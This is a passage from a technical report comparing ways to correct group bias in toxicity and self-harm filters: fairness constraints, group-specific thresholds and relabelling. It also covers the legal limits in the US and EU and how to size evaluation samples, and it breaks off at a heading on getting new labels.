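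In a toxicity filter, the good outcome is being judged harmless, so the equivalent mistake is marking harmless posts as toxic, and the equivalent constraint is equal false positive rates. Annotators still record 810 of B's 900 harmless posts as harmless. Those 810 are a random sample of the 900, so the false positive rate measured on them is correct.

Annotators for a self-harm filter may make the opposite mistake and miss real risk in one group's messages. The messages they record as harmful are then a random sample of the truly harmful ones, so the measured detection rate is correct and the team should equalise it. In general, a rate is safe to equalise if it is calculated over posts with a label that annotators never apply wrongly. Wang and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, because their annotators make mistakes in both directions, which leaves no safe rate.

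A more extreme example shows how the constraint can improve accuracy. Suppose annotators label 60% of B's harmless posts as harmful. A post from B with a 10% chance of being harmful then has a 64% chance of being labeled harmful, and every post from B has at least a 60% chance. Standard training with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag every post from B. Requiring equal false positive rates prevents this unless the filter also flags every harmless post from A, which would cause far too many errors if A is much larger than B.

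Equalized odds doesn't have this benefit. In Case 1 the original filter is fair to both groups, but B's measured detection rate of 44.5% violates equalized odds, so the constraint rules out a filter the team should keep. Blum and Stangl show that this happens whenever annotators mislabel in this way. A team that required both rates to be equal would do worse than one that required equality only for the right rate.

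Blum and Stangl also show that reweighting the training data can work. The team would give each of B's posts recorded as harmless a weight of 2.1, which restores the 9-to-1 ratio of harmless to harmful posts found in A. This method relies heavily on the groups having the same base rate. If B's posts really were harmful more often, the new weights would erase a true difference.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend the result and clarify what it means for the choice of repair. They show that random mistakes change the probability that a post is recorded as harmful in a simple way:

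$$\text{probability of a harmful label}=e+(1-e-m)\times\text{true probability of harm}.$$

For group B, the probability that a post is labelled harmful is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the true probability. This keeps the posts in the same order, so if the scores match the recorded labels, a threshold of 0.55 for B selects the same posts as a threshold of 0.5 on the true probabilities. Sharma and Deshpande also prove that under Blum and Stangl's kind of mislabelling, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint is a set of group thresholds on the true probabilities, so the favourable result applies to both constrained training and group-specific thresholds.

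Equal base rates are a strong condition for toxicity data, where the rates often differ widely between groups. Sharma and Deshpande show that even without equal base rates, a classifier that equalizes the safe rate across groups on the recorded labels also equalizes it on the true labels, provided the labeling mistakes are random and one-sided. However, when base rates are unequal, the constrained filter is no longer guaranteed to be the most accurate one.

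Sharma and Deshpande relax another condition by letting the classifier decline to decide uncertain cases, which a website could send to moderators. Recovery is then possible for any data distribution, as long as the best classifier of this kind already satisfies the constraint on the cases it decides. But they call these models of bias too simple to represent real social bias.

### Mistakes that follow dialect

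Blum and Stangl's proof assumes that every harmless post in the group is equally likely to be mislabeled. The dialect research reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues suggests that real mistakes often depend on wording. If annotators read one dialect as hostile, the posts they still label harmless are those with the fewest features of the dialect, rather than a random sample of the group's harmless posts. A filter trained on these annotators' labels seldom flags such posts.

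This happens in Case 2, where a team that follows the advice to equalise false positive rates would leave the filter unchanged. A self-harm filter has the same weakness. If annotators overlook despair when one group expresses it in its own idiom, the messages they label harmful are the ones in more familiar language, and detection rates on those messages are poor evidence of how well the filter catches the ones they overlooked.

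Knowing the true rates wouldn't fix the filter in Case 2 either. It flags 80% of B's harmful posts and 80% of the mislabelled harmless ones, so its scores don't seem to separate the two. To lower B's true false positive rate to 5%, the team could wrongly flag at most 45 posts. Even if all 45 came from the 90 mislabelled posts, the filter would flag only half of those, and if the harmful posts have similar scores, it would flag only about half of them too. New thresholds can't fix this because the annotators' mistake has changed how the filter ranks posts within the group.

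### Injected bias in experiments

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested fairness methods by deliberately damaging the training data. They used one synthetic dataset and four tabular datasets on subjects such as credit and reoffending. In some tests they flipped between 0% and 90% of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels, and in others they removed some of the group's records. They always measured the results on unaltered labels.

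Many of the methods became much less fair or less accurate as the damage to the data grew, and were often less fair than ordinary logistic regression. Two forms of reweighting and the reductions method stayed stable throughout. Hardt and colleagues' correction after training kept its fairness reasonably stable on all but one dataset when records were missing, but the reductions method was steadier on fairness and accuracy together.

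This is some evidence for training-time constraints, but it isn't a fair test of group thresholds. The toolkit's version of the correction starts from yes-or-no decisions and requires exact equalized odds, and a team can avoid both limitations. The label flips were also random and one-sided, a kind of error that constraints can handle, according to the theory.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) are less encouraging about constraints in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They tested Blum and Stangl's ideas by training with an equalized-odds constraint on a limited number of synthetic examples. Even simple models needed a lot of data to recover from missing records, and with smaller datasets and mild bias the constraint did no better than standard training. It also struggled with the other kinds of bias they injected. Consistent with Blum and Stangl's analysis,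 they point out that equalized odds rules out the best classifier when mistakes differ between groups.

*GFLC* (2025), which proposes a method for correcting labels, summarizes several earlier experiments similarly. Applying fairness constraints to wrong labels can lower accuracy for the groups whose labels were right, and some fairness methods end up more biased than methods that ignore fairness.

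### Relabelling instead

An alternative is to repair the labels. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared this with changes to training, using the larger of the two tweet datasets where Sap and colleagues had found dialect bias.

One of their training methods adds a second model whose only input is a tweet's estimated dialect. Training the two models together reduces the main model's incentive to rely on dialect, and the team then discards the second model. Another method trains only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for an initial model to classify correctly.

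The relabelling used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into the English typical of white users. A tweet that annotators had marked as toxic was relabelled harmless if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 African American English tweets marked as toxic, or 12%.

The first column below gives the false positive rate for tweets in the dialect. The other columns use a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race.

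| | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 points |
| Second model for dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 points |

Relabelling did best on both measures, but about two thirds of the gap between Black and white authors remained. The gap is a rough measure because nobody labelled those tweets for toxicity, so Zhou and colleagues had to assume that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The false positive rates come from the original labels, so they leave out the harmless tweets that annotators had marked as toxic, which are the tweets relabelling should help most.

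Relabelling also lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 92.3 to 91.6. Some of this drop may not be a real loss, since the score counts it as an error when the model correctly leaves up a mislabelled tweet. But every changed label was for a tweet in the same dialect and went from toxic to harmless, so the model may simply have learned to flag that dialect less often overall. If so, a higher threshold for the dialect might have had some of the same effect. Zhou and colleagues tested neither group thresholds nor a constraint on error rates.

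They call the method a proof of concept and warn strongly against using it in practice. When three of them checked 50 of the new labels, they agreed with 84% on average. If that rate holds for all 954 tweets, they would dispute the new harmless label on about 150. They recommend hiring speakers of the dialect or experts on it instead.

Newer language models might rewrite or relabel posts more reliably, but they are also biased. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, reports that models' labels are biased in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. A team that relabels everything with one model could replace the annotators' group-dependent mistakes with the model's.

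### How many good labels are enough?

Careful labels are expensive, so a team may have them for only a small part of its data. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, simulated this with Borkan and colleagues' comments. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments, or 5%, and replaced the labels of the other 878,620 with the predictions of partly trained neural networks. These predictions exaggerate the human labels' biases about identity groups. They are also wrong more often on difficult comments, which makes them more realistic than randomly flipped labels.

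Training on all the labels and then continuing on only the human ones, which made up 5% of the total, gave the best ranking, with an AUC of 94.9%. A model with separate outputs for the human and poor labels reached 94.7% even without that extra training. Training on the human labels alone gave about 94.2%, as did training on all the labels without distinguishing between them. Adding 19 times as many poor labels therefore made almost no difference unless the method treated the two kinds differently.

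The better ranking did little to reduce one kind of bias. Nanda and colleagues took pairs of harmless comments, one mentioning an identity group and one not, and checked which scored higher. With an unbiased model, each would score higher about half the time, but every model scored the comment with the identity mention higher about 68% of the time. The model trained only on human labels did best, by less than a percentage point. Nanda and colleagues call the human labels "clean" but acknowledge that these labels are only less biased, so some of the remaining bias may come from them.

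They also tried a corrected loss, but it had practical problems. They estimated that 5% of harmless comments and 40% of toxic ones were mislabeled, but had little confidence in the second figure because they had so few clearly toxic examples. The correction also distorted the scores because it favored scores very close to zero. After further training on the human labels, the corrected loss did no better or worse than the simpler methods.

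All these differences depend heavily on the quality of the poor labels. When Nanda and colleagues raised the accuracy of the synthetic labels from 95% to 95.5%, the benefit of finishing training on human labels shrank from 0.6 points of AUC to 0.1.

Adding more annotators who share the same bias may not help. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a majority vote among a few annotators can amplify a bias they share. Suppose each annotator independently marks 40% of A's borderline posts and 60% of B's as harmful, a gap of 20 points. A majority of three marks 35% and 65%, a gap of 30 points, and a majority of five widens the gap to about 37. Majority voting does reduce mistakes that are independent and uncommon. If each annotator independently marks 10% of harmless posts as harmful, a majority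 of three wrongly marks fewer than 3%.

Singer and colleagues' remedy adjusts the labels combined from annotators' verdicts until nearly the same share of each group is labeled harmful. This would be risky in toxicity data because it would also remove real differences in base rates between the groups.

A team can save money by relabelling only the posts whose labels are most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) looks for suspect labels separately in each group, so that one group's scores don't affect which labels are flagged in another. Its hate speech test uses posts that have two labels. One comes from asking annotators directly whether the post is hate speech. The other, which is better, combines answers to questions about eight aspects of the post, such as whether it incites violence. Having both labels makes it possible to test the method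 on mistakes people really made. But like other methods that compare labels with a model's scores, it may overlook mistakes that the model has learned.

How much reviewers must read to correct the labels also depends on whether annotators over-flagged harmless posts or missed harmful ones. In the example, all of B's wrong labels are among the 190 posts recorded as harmful, so reviewers would find one in about every two posts they read. If annotators had instead missed 30 of B's 100 harmful posts, the wrong labels would be among the 930 posts recorded as harmless, and reviewers would find one in every 31 posts on average. Missed self-harm therefore takes much more reading to correct than over-flagged dialect.

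### Is either repair more robust?

Both repairs use the same labels. Either can work if the labelling mistakes are random and all in the same direction, provided the team equalises the safe rate. But if the filter has learned the mistakes, neither repair can detect or close the gap. The reductions method did somewhat better in Sharma and colleagues' tests, but these covered only tabular data with randomly flipped labels, and no comparable test exists for toxicity.

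Group thresholds are easier to correct once a team has some trustworthy labels. Choosing a few thresholds takes far fewer labels than training a model, so the team can set them on a relabelled sample even if the training data are still biased, and adjust them when it finds more mistakes. A MinDiff penalty can use a relabelled sample too, but the rest of the training objective would still reward the model for reproducing the old labels, and changing the result means retraining.

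If the annotators' bias has distorted how the classifier ranks examples within a group, new thresholds will help little. The team then has to correct the training labels, or at least finish training on accurate ones, before choosing between fairness constraints and group-specific thresholds.

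## Can a filter know the group, and may it use it?

Group thresholds require the filter to assign each post to a group before deciding whether to flag it. This is usually easy when groups are defined by whom a post mentions, because the post shows whom it is about. When groups are defined by who wrote the post, the filter usually has to guess the author's race, health or first language, and wrong guesses weaken the correction. A training-time constraint avoids this difficulty because the finished filter needs no group data. Experiments on images suggest that such a filter can still treat groups differently, though some researchers claim it can't.

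### Where the group comes from

A word list will find most posts that mention Muslims or gay people. It will miss coded references, and if it contains "black" it will count a post about black coffee as a mention of race. A classifier trained on posts with labelled mentions should make fewer of these mistakes.

Evidence of an author's group comes from the writing or the account. A message such as "thanks, see you at 8" contains almost no evidence for a dialect estimate like the one Sap and colleagues used. An account's last hundred posts contain many more clues, but new accounts have no history, and the website would have to build a profile of each user. Names, locations, language settings and profile photographs are also unreliable clues. A language setting, for example, shows which language someone is comfortable reading, which may not be their first. A history of depression may not show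 in either the account or the post.

The labels used to train a group classifier can also be wrong. Delaney and colleagues warn that outsiders assigned the race and religion labels in their text data from a few coarse categories, which may not match how people describe themselves.

To correct dialect bias, the filter may not need to know the author's race. If features of the dialect push the scores up, the group that needs correction is posts written in the dialect, whoever wrote them. A Black author who writes in standard English would get no correction, but probably wouldn't need one.

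### What wrong guesses cost

In the earlier threshold example, group B's false positive rate was 12% at a threshold of 0.5 and 6% at 0.65, while group A's was 5% at 0.5. Suppose that at 0.65, A's false positive rate would be 2% and its detection rate 70%. Now suppose the filter has to guess the group. It recognises 70% of B's posts and wrongly assigns 10% of A's posts to B, and these mistakes are unrelated to the posts' toxicity scores. B's false positive rate is then

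$$0.7\times6\%+0.3\times12\%=7.8\%.$$

| | A: false positive rate, detection rate | B: false positive rate, detection rate | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 5%, 80% | 12%, 85% | 7 points |
| 0.65 for B, groups known | 5%, 80% | 6%, 76% | 1 point |
| 0.65 for posts guessed to be B's | 4.7%, 79% | 7.8%, 78.7% | 3.1 points |

The correction still removes more than half of the gap. The team could remove more by raising the threshold for posts guessed to be B's until their false positive rate is about 3.4%, which would bring B's overall rate down to 6%. But the filter would miss more harm in the posts it correctly identifies as B's, and the people who wrote the other 30% would get no help. The team would also need the true groups for a sample of posts to know how far to raise the threshold.

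Wrong guesses matter more when B is small. If B writes only 50 of every 1,000 posts, the filter will correctly assign 35 posts to B and wrongly assign 95 of A's posts to B. Almost three quarters of the posts with the more lenient threshold will come from A.

In practice, the filter's mistakes about group are probably related to the scores. Raising the threshold for B helps only the 54 harmless posts from B that score between 0.5 and 0.65. If the filter recognises all 54 as B's, B's false positive rate falls to 6%, however many other posts it assigns to the wrong group. If it recognises only ten of them, the rate falls only to 10.9%. Dialect may be a favourable case, since posts with many dialect features are both easier to recognise and more likely to get inflated scores.

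### Wrong groups when choosing the thresholds

A team can also fit the correction on wrong group data, even if the filter later has the right group for each decision. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies this situation for Hardt and colleagues' original method, which starts from yes-or-no decisions.

Random mistakes in the group records make the filter look fairer than it is. If A and B are the same size, with true false positive rates of 5% and 12%, and the team's records give the wrong group for 20% of each, B's measured rate is 80% of 12% plus 20% of 5%, or 10.6%. A's is 6.4%. The measured gap is 4.2 points instead of 7, so the team corrects too little. If half of the records are wrong, the groups look identical and the method normally leaves the filter unchanged.

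Awasthi and colleagues prove that the correction can't widen the gap in either error rate under two conditions:

- Among posts with the same true label and true group, the filter's decisions are unrelated to which posts have the wrong group recorded.
- The share of A's posts recorded as B's and the share of B's posts recorded as A's add up to no more than 100%, for harmful and harmless posts alike, and neither share is 100%.

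They also show that the guarantee can fail without these conditions. The correction can make the filter less fair after a moderate violation of the condition on decisions or a tiny violation of the limit on mistakes.

The limit on mistakes is easy to meet. In one test, Awasthi and colleagues used data on 1,885 people to predict whether they had used various drugs in the past decade. They guessed each person's gender from two personality scores, and 40% of the guesses were wrong. For amphetamines, the correction still reduced the gap between men and women from 8.5 points to 7.6 among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. The overall error rate rose from 31.7% to 33.9%. With the true gender, it rose to 35.2%, because a stronger correction also reduces accuracy more. For cannabis, the gap among non-users grew from 5.2 points to 7.3. Awasthi and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the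 small sample, and that gap also grew when they used the true gender.

The condition that the two classifiers' mistakes be unrelated is harder for a text filter to meet. If the harm classifier and the dialect classifier both use the text of the same post, the same words can cause errors in both. In another test, Awasthi and colleagues corrupted the group records only for people whose outcome the original classifier had predicted wrongly. On census data, moderate corruption then made the corrected classifier far less fair. They advise against using the method when the conditions are likely to fail.

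Account data may have an advantage here. Awasthi and colleagues give the example of guessing race from a surname while judging creditworthiness from income. In moderation, the wording of a particular post is less likely to cause errors in a guess based on the user's surname. But their proof assumes that the filter has the true group when it makes each decision, which a moderation filter usually won't. They leave mistakes about the group at that stage to future work.

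### Does a constrained filter treat groups alike?

Lohaus and colleagues tested whether networks trained with a fairness penalty learn people's groups without being given them as an input. They used celebrity photographs and nine attributes, such as "smiling" and "young". In each of 72 pairings, one attribute was the prediction target and another defined the groups. The penalty discouraged differences between groups in the rate of positive decisions, which correspond to flags in a harm filter. They then trained a simple classifier to recover the group from the network's last layer.

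In 71 of the 72 pairings, heavier penalties went with more accurate recovery of the group, and the correlation was statistically significant in 62. When networks were trained to predict whether a person was labelled "attractive", accuracy at recovering gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%. The penalty made the networks better at telling the groups apart, presumably because this lets them raise borderline cases' scores in one group and lower them in the other.

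To examine this, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that openly uses the group. It has two outputs, or "heads". One head, f, predicts the target, and the other, g, predicts the group. After training, the team combines them:

$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2.$$

The decision is positive when F is above 0. The team chooses the numbers a₁ and a₂ on validation data to get the most accurate classifier within the permitted gap.

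In a harm filter, this would work like group-specific thresholds. Suppose f is the log-odds of harm, so that f = 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5 and f = 0.62 to a score of 0.65, and g is 1 for posts from B and 0 for posts from A. With a₁ = −0.62 and a₂ = 0, the filter flags A's posts if they score above 0.5 and B's if they score above 0.65. If the network can't determine the group and g is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.58.

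The two heads can then become one. Each head multiplies the outputs of the network's last layer, z(x), by its own weights (w_f or w_g) and adds its own constant (b_f or b_g). The combined score therefore needs only one set of weights, w, and one constant, b:

$$F(x)=w\cdot z(x)+b,\qquad\text{where } w=w_f+a_1w_g\ \text{ and }\ b=b_f+a_1b_g+a_2.$$

The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary classifier. It neither takes group data as input nor outputs a group, but it still applies different thresholds to different groups. Delaney and colleagues adapted this method to text and to gaps in error rates.

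Lohaus and colleagues found values of a₁ and a₂ that reproduced the decisions of networks trained with the penalty about as closely as another penalised network trained with a different random seed did. They then replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other group. For the most strongly constrained networks predicting "attractive", up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with roughly 7% after retraining with a new seed. When the penalty had reduced a gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the network was treating the groups differently.

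These results undermine the claim that a filter treats groups alike just because it receives no group data. Lohaus and colleagues attribute that claim to several papers, including Agarwal and colleagues' paper on reductions. But they tested only images, where gender is easy to see, and they don't claim that every fairness method behaves this way. They expect a different result from methods that try to remove group information from the network, such as adversarial training.

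The results may apply less to constraints on error rates. A perfect filter has equal error rates, but it still flags a larger share of posts from a group whose posts are more often harmful. Requiring equal flagging rates would force it to make mistakes that depend on the group, while requiring equal false positive rates might only mean that a filter has to stop reacting to words such as "gay". A text filter can detect those words, so it would be worth running the same test on a toxicity model before a company relied on a constraint to show that it treats everyone alike.

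### Employment tests and moderation in US law

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race) and disparate impact (using an apparently neutral rule that harms one group more). Some fixes for disparate impact can themselves be unlawful disparate treatment.

The clearest ban on group thresholds is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*. Since 1991, it has made it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same subsection bans adjusting scores or otherwise altering results on that basis, so subtracting 0.15 from one group's scores would also be unlawful. The ban applies when employers and similar bodies select or refer people for jobs or promotion.

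The employment ban doesn't apply to an ordinary website that moderates its users' posts, because the website isn't selecting people for jobs. The ban would be much more likely to apply to a company that used a toxicity filter to screen job applicants' posts. Other discrimination laws could still affect moderation, and the employment ban doesn't settle how courts would apply them.

Lohaus and colleagues describe a disagreement among legal scholars about whether fairness constraints in training are safer than changing scores afterwards. Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that building fairness into the initial design is safer. Bent argued in 2019 that using racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the data are used only in training. Hellman argued in 2020 that using protected characteristics when making a decision can be acceptable, because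 disparate treatment depends on intent.

Lohaus and colleagues think the answer depends on how the particular system behaves. Courts accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment, such as proof that "similarly situated" people in another group systematically fared better. They argue that if a constrained network makes almost the same decisions as one with explicit group thresholds, the same evidence should count against both.

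They also describe a possible defence, which they think would work only in very narrow circumstances. Two people with the same score may not be similarly situated if biased labels produced the scores. Suppose annotators wrongly marked one dialect as toxic, and the filter learned to add 0.15 to the score of any post written in it. A post in that dialect that scores 0.6 is then less likely to be harmful than a post in standard English with the same score, and a higher threshold for the dialect removes the advantage that speakers of standard English had. To use this defence, a company would need good evidence that the labels were biased, which is another reason to relabel a sample.

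### Sensitive data in the European Union

Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives organisations more freedom than US law to correct indirect discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate impact. The main obstacle in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bans processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. The ban probably also covers guessing an author's ethnicity from dialect, because this creates information about ethnicity.

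The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of "high-risk" AI systems use sensitive data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. Providers of other AI systems and organisations that deploy AI systems can now use such data too. This matters for moderation because most toxicity filters are probably not high-risk under the Act.

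The conditions remain strict. The data must be strictly necessary to find and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The team must also:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse of the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and control who has access;
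- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends;
- record why it needed the data.

Article 4a permits this work but doesn't require these other providers and deployers to do it.

The strict standard was disputed. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended continuing to allow the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary and within clear limits. Parliament then restored the strict necessity standard for all AI systems, according to Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*.

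These conditions fit a training-time constraint better than thresholds based on the author's group. A team could use sensitive data on a sample of authors to train the constrained filter, check the result and then delete the data. Author-group thresholds require the author's group for every decision the filter makes. The deletion rule makes it hard for a company to argue that the correction is never finished and so the data remain necessary. Because the data can't be shared, a website that buys filtering from another company would have to receive a score and apply the thresholds itself instead of sending the author's group to the supplier.

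Thresholds based on the group a post mentions raise fewer problems, because a post about Muslims doesn't necessarily reveal anyone's religion. The sentence "I am a gay man" does reveal something sensitive about its author, but the filter has to process that sentence anyway. Collecting sensitive data for testing may be harder to justify for mentioned groups, since invented sentences could sometimes be used instead.

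Data protection rules may change again. In October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on a separate package that would weaken data protection and make personal data available for AI training (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). This is only their negotiating position, so it doesn't change what a team may do now.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms report twice a year and other services once, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*.

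These reports needn't reveal a gap between groups. A website with equal numbers of harmless posts from A and B could report a single false positive rate of 8.5%, the average of the two groups' rates of 5% and 12%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law doesn't specify what "accuracy" means, which posts to measure it on or whose judgement counts as correct. Accuracy ordinarily means the share of all decisions that are right, which is a poor measure when harm is rare because a filter that flags nothing scores well.

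Language is a partial exception. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, and the template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) includes this requirement. The breakdown could show that a filter works badly in Portuguese, but not that it works badly for a dialect of Portuguese or for people writing in their second language.

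### Objections to using the group

When a filter infers the mentioned group or the dialect from the text alone, identical posts always get the same threshold. Identical posts can get different decisions only with filters that use information about the account. The common objection that group thresholds apply different rules to the same words can therefore hold only for those filters.

Sometimes it is right to treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them, because a reclaimed slur means one thing from a member of the group and another from someone attacking it. But the website would have to explain to a user that it removed a post because of a guess about the user's race, which might be wrong, and few companies would want to defend that.

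Abusive users might also try to exploit a group's higher threshold, for instance by imitating its dialect. If the filter scores the dialect too high, however, the imitation will also raise the post's score, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Changing a profile photograph or a stated identity does not raise the score, so thresholds based on account data are easier to exploit. In the example, an abuser from A who passed as a member of B could post messages scoring up to 0.65. If every abuser in A did this, the filter's detection rate for A would fall from 80% to 70%. A constrained network that has learned to infer the group may be exploitable in the same way, although users would find it harder to discover how.

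Profiling is the most serious objection to thresholds for author groups. A record of which users are probably Black, Muslim or depressed could leak, or a government could demand it. A website can reduce the risk by estimating dialect from each post and discarding the estimate immediately, or by letting users choose whether to state their group. Only some users would do so, and those who most fear being identified may be the least likely to. An estimate from the post alone will often be enough when a gap comes from how people write. If the gap comes from something the text doesn't show, group thresholds would require collecting personal information, so a training-time constraint fitted on a small sample of volunteers is easier to defend.

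Delaney and colleagues describe their thresholds as a form of positive discrimination, which can be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. They recommend adjusting thresholds only after correcting biases and errors in data collection, so that the adjustment doesn't hide them. That advice also applies to training-time constraints.

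## How can a team test the two repairs on its own filter?

A team can test the repairs by training several versions of its filter and evaluating them all on the same carefully relabelled texts. The labels are usually the main expense. About 1,100 random texts per group are enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 5% from one of 8%. If 5% of texts are harmful, the team needs about 21,800 per group to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 75%.

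### Choosing the group and the error

Before seeing any results, the team should write down which groups it will compare, which error rate it wants to equalise, how large a gap it will allow and how many extra errors of the other kind it will accept. The figures people see can change what they choose. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked 24 machine learning practitioners to pick one of three toxicity classifiers, the kind of fairness measure they saw affected which models they considered fair.

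A team should choose its measure based on what happens after the filter flags a message. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) takes this approach with hospital software. Because late treatment of sepsis can kill, the paper proposes comparing how many cases the software misses in each group at a fixed alarm rate. A self-harm filter that alerts a small team of counsellors could use the same measure. If the counsellors can read 200 messages a day, the team needs to know whose messages don't reach them.

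*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of Facebook's methods, points out that infra-marginality is a practical problem in moderation, because posts that are easy to classify change the error rates. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 108 of a group's 900 harmless posts, or 12%. If the group's members then post 900 birthday greetings, which the filter leaves alone, the rate falls to 6%, although the filter treats the original posts as before. Abusers could also flood a website with obvious abuse to raise their group's detection rate, and a system that equalises detection rates would then become more lenient towards the group.

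Facebook's researchers preferred to compare what share of each group's posts scoring near the threshold is harmful. They fit a line through the labels of these posts, giving the most weight to posts closest to the threshold, and read off its value at the threshold. If half of A's posts at the threshold are harmful but only 14% of B's, the filter is much stricter with B. Telling 50% from 40% takes about 385 posts per group scoring near the threshold. The measure doesn't show how many people the filter wrongs, so a team should report it alongside the error rates.

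### How many texts?

The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of finding a gap that isn't there (5% significance) and to want an 80% chance of finding one that is (80% power). For two groups with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of texts needed from each is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For false positive rates of 5% and 8%, n is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 harmless texts. The table also shows how many randomly chosen texts a team would have to label to find enough of the right kind.

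| True rates in the two groups | Needed per group | Random texts, 5% harmful | Random texts, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: 5% and 12% | 245 harmless | 260 | 250 |
| False positives: 5% and 8% | 1,055 harmless | 1,110 | 1,070 |
| Detection: 80% and 65% | 135 harmful | 2,700 | 13,500 |
| Detection: 80% and 75% | 1,090 harmful | 21,800 | 109,000 |

A large sample from one group can't fully make up for a small sample from another. Even with unlimited labelled texts from A, a team would still need about 640 harmless texts from B to tell A's 5% from B's 8%. Testing more groups also requires more texts. If a team makes eight separate comparisons and no real gaps exist, the chance of finding at least one false gap is about a third. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by eight brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of harmless texts needed from each group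 from 1,055 to about 1,720.

Comparing two versions of the filter takes fewer texts if both classify the same ones. If q is the share of texts they classify differently and d is the difference between their error rates, the team needs about 7.84 × (q − d²)/d² texts. Suppose the two versions have false positive rates of 6% and 8% for B and classify 6% of B's harmless posts differently. The team then needs about 1,170 harmless posts from B, compared with 2,550 for each version if it used separate samples.

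### Drawing the sample

The sample has to include texts the filter left up, but most of them are harmless, so a plain random sample wastes many labels. In stratified sampling, the team divides texts into bands and samples some more heavily than others. It then weights each sampled text by the number of texts in its band divided by the number sampled from that band. Here is an invented example with 100,000 posts from one group.

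| Score | Posts | Sampled | Weight | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (flagged) | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| Below 0.1 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 5 | 400 |

The estimated detection rate is 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 4,000 of 95,000, or 4.2%. Without the weights, the estimates would be 90% and 20%.

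Compared with labeling 3,000 random posts, this design cuts the margin of error on the false positive rate from about 0.7 points to 0.3, but the margin on the detection rate hardly improves and stays at about 6 points. The detection estimate remains imprecise because each of the five harmful posts found in the lowest band stands for 80. If the reviewers had found eight, the estimated detection rate would have been 76%. If the team instead took 300, 850 and 1,850 posts from the three bands, it could estimate the detection rate as precisely with 3,000 labels as with about 4,400 random ones.

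Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, and the estimate then corrects for that chance (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Using the risk score made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. In the paper's simulation, sampling in proportion to the score made the margin of error 46% narrower, but the margin was almost three times as wide as that when sampling used the fourth power of the score.

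Pinterest counts views instead of posts, which works well for measuring missed abuse, because a post that a million people see does more damage than one nobody reads. For wrongful removals, counting posts makes more sense, since a post stops getting views once it is removed.

### Getting new labels

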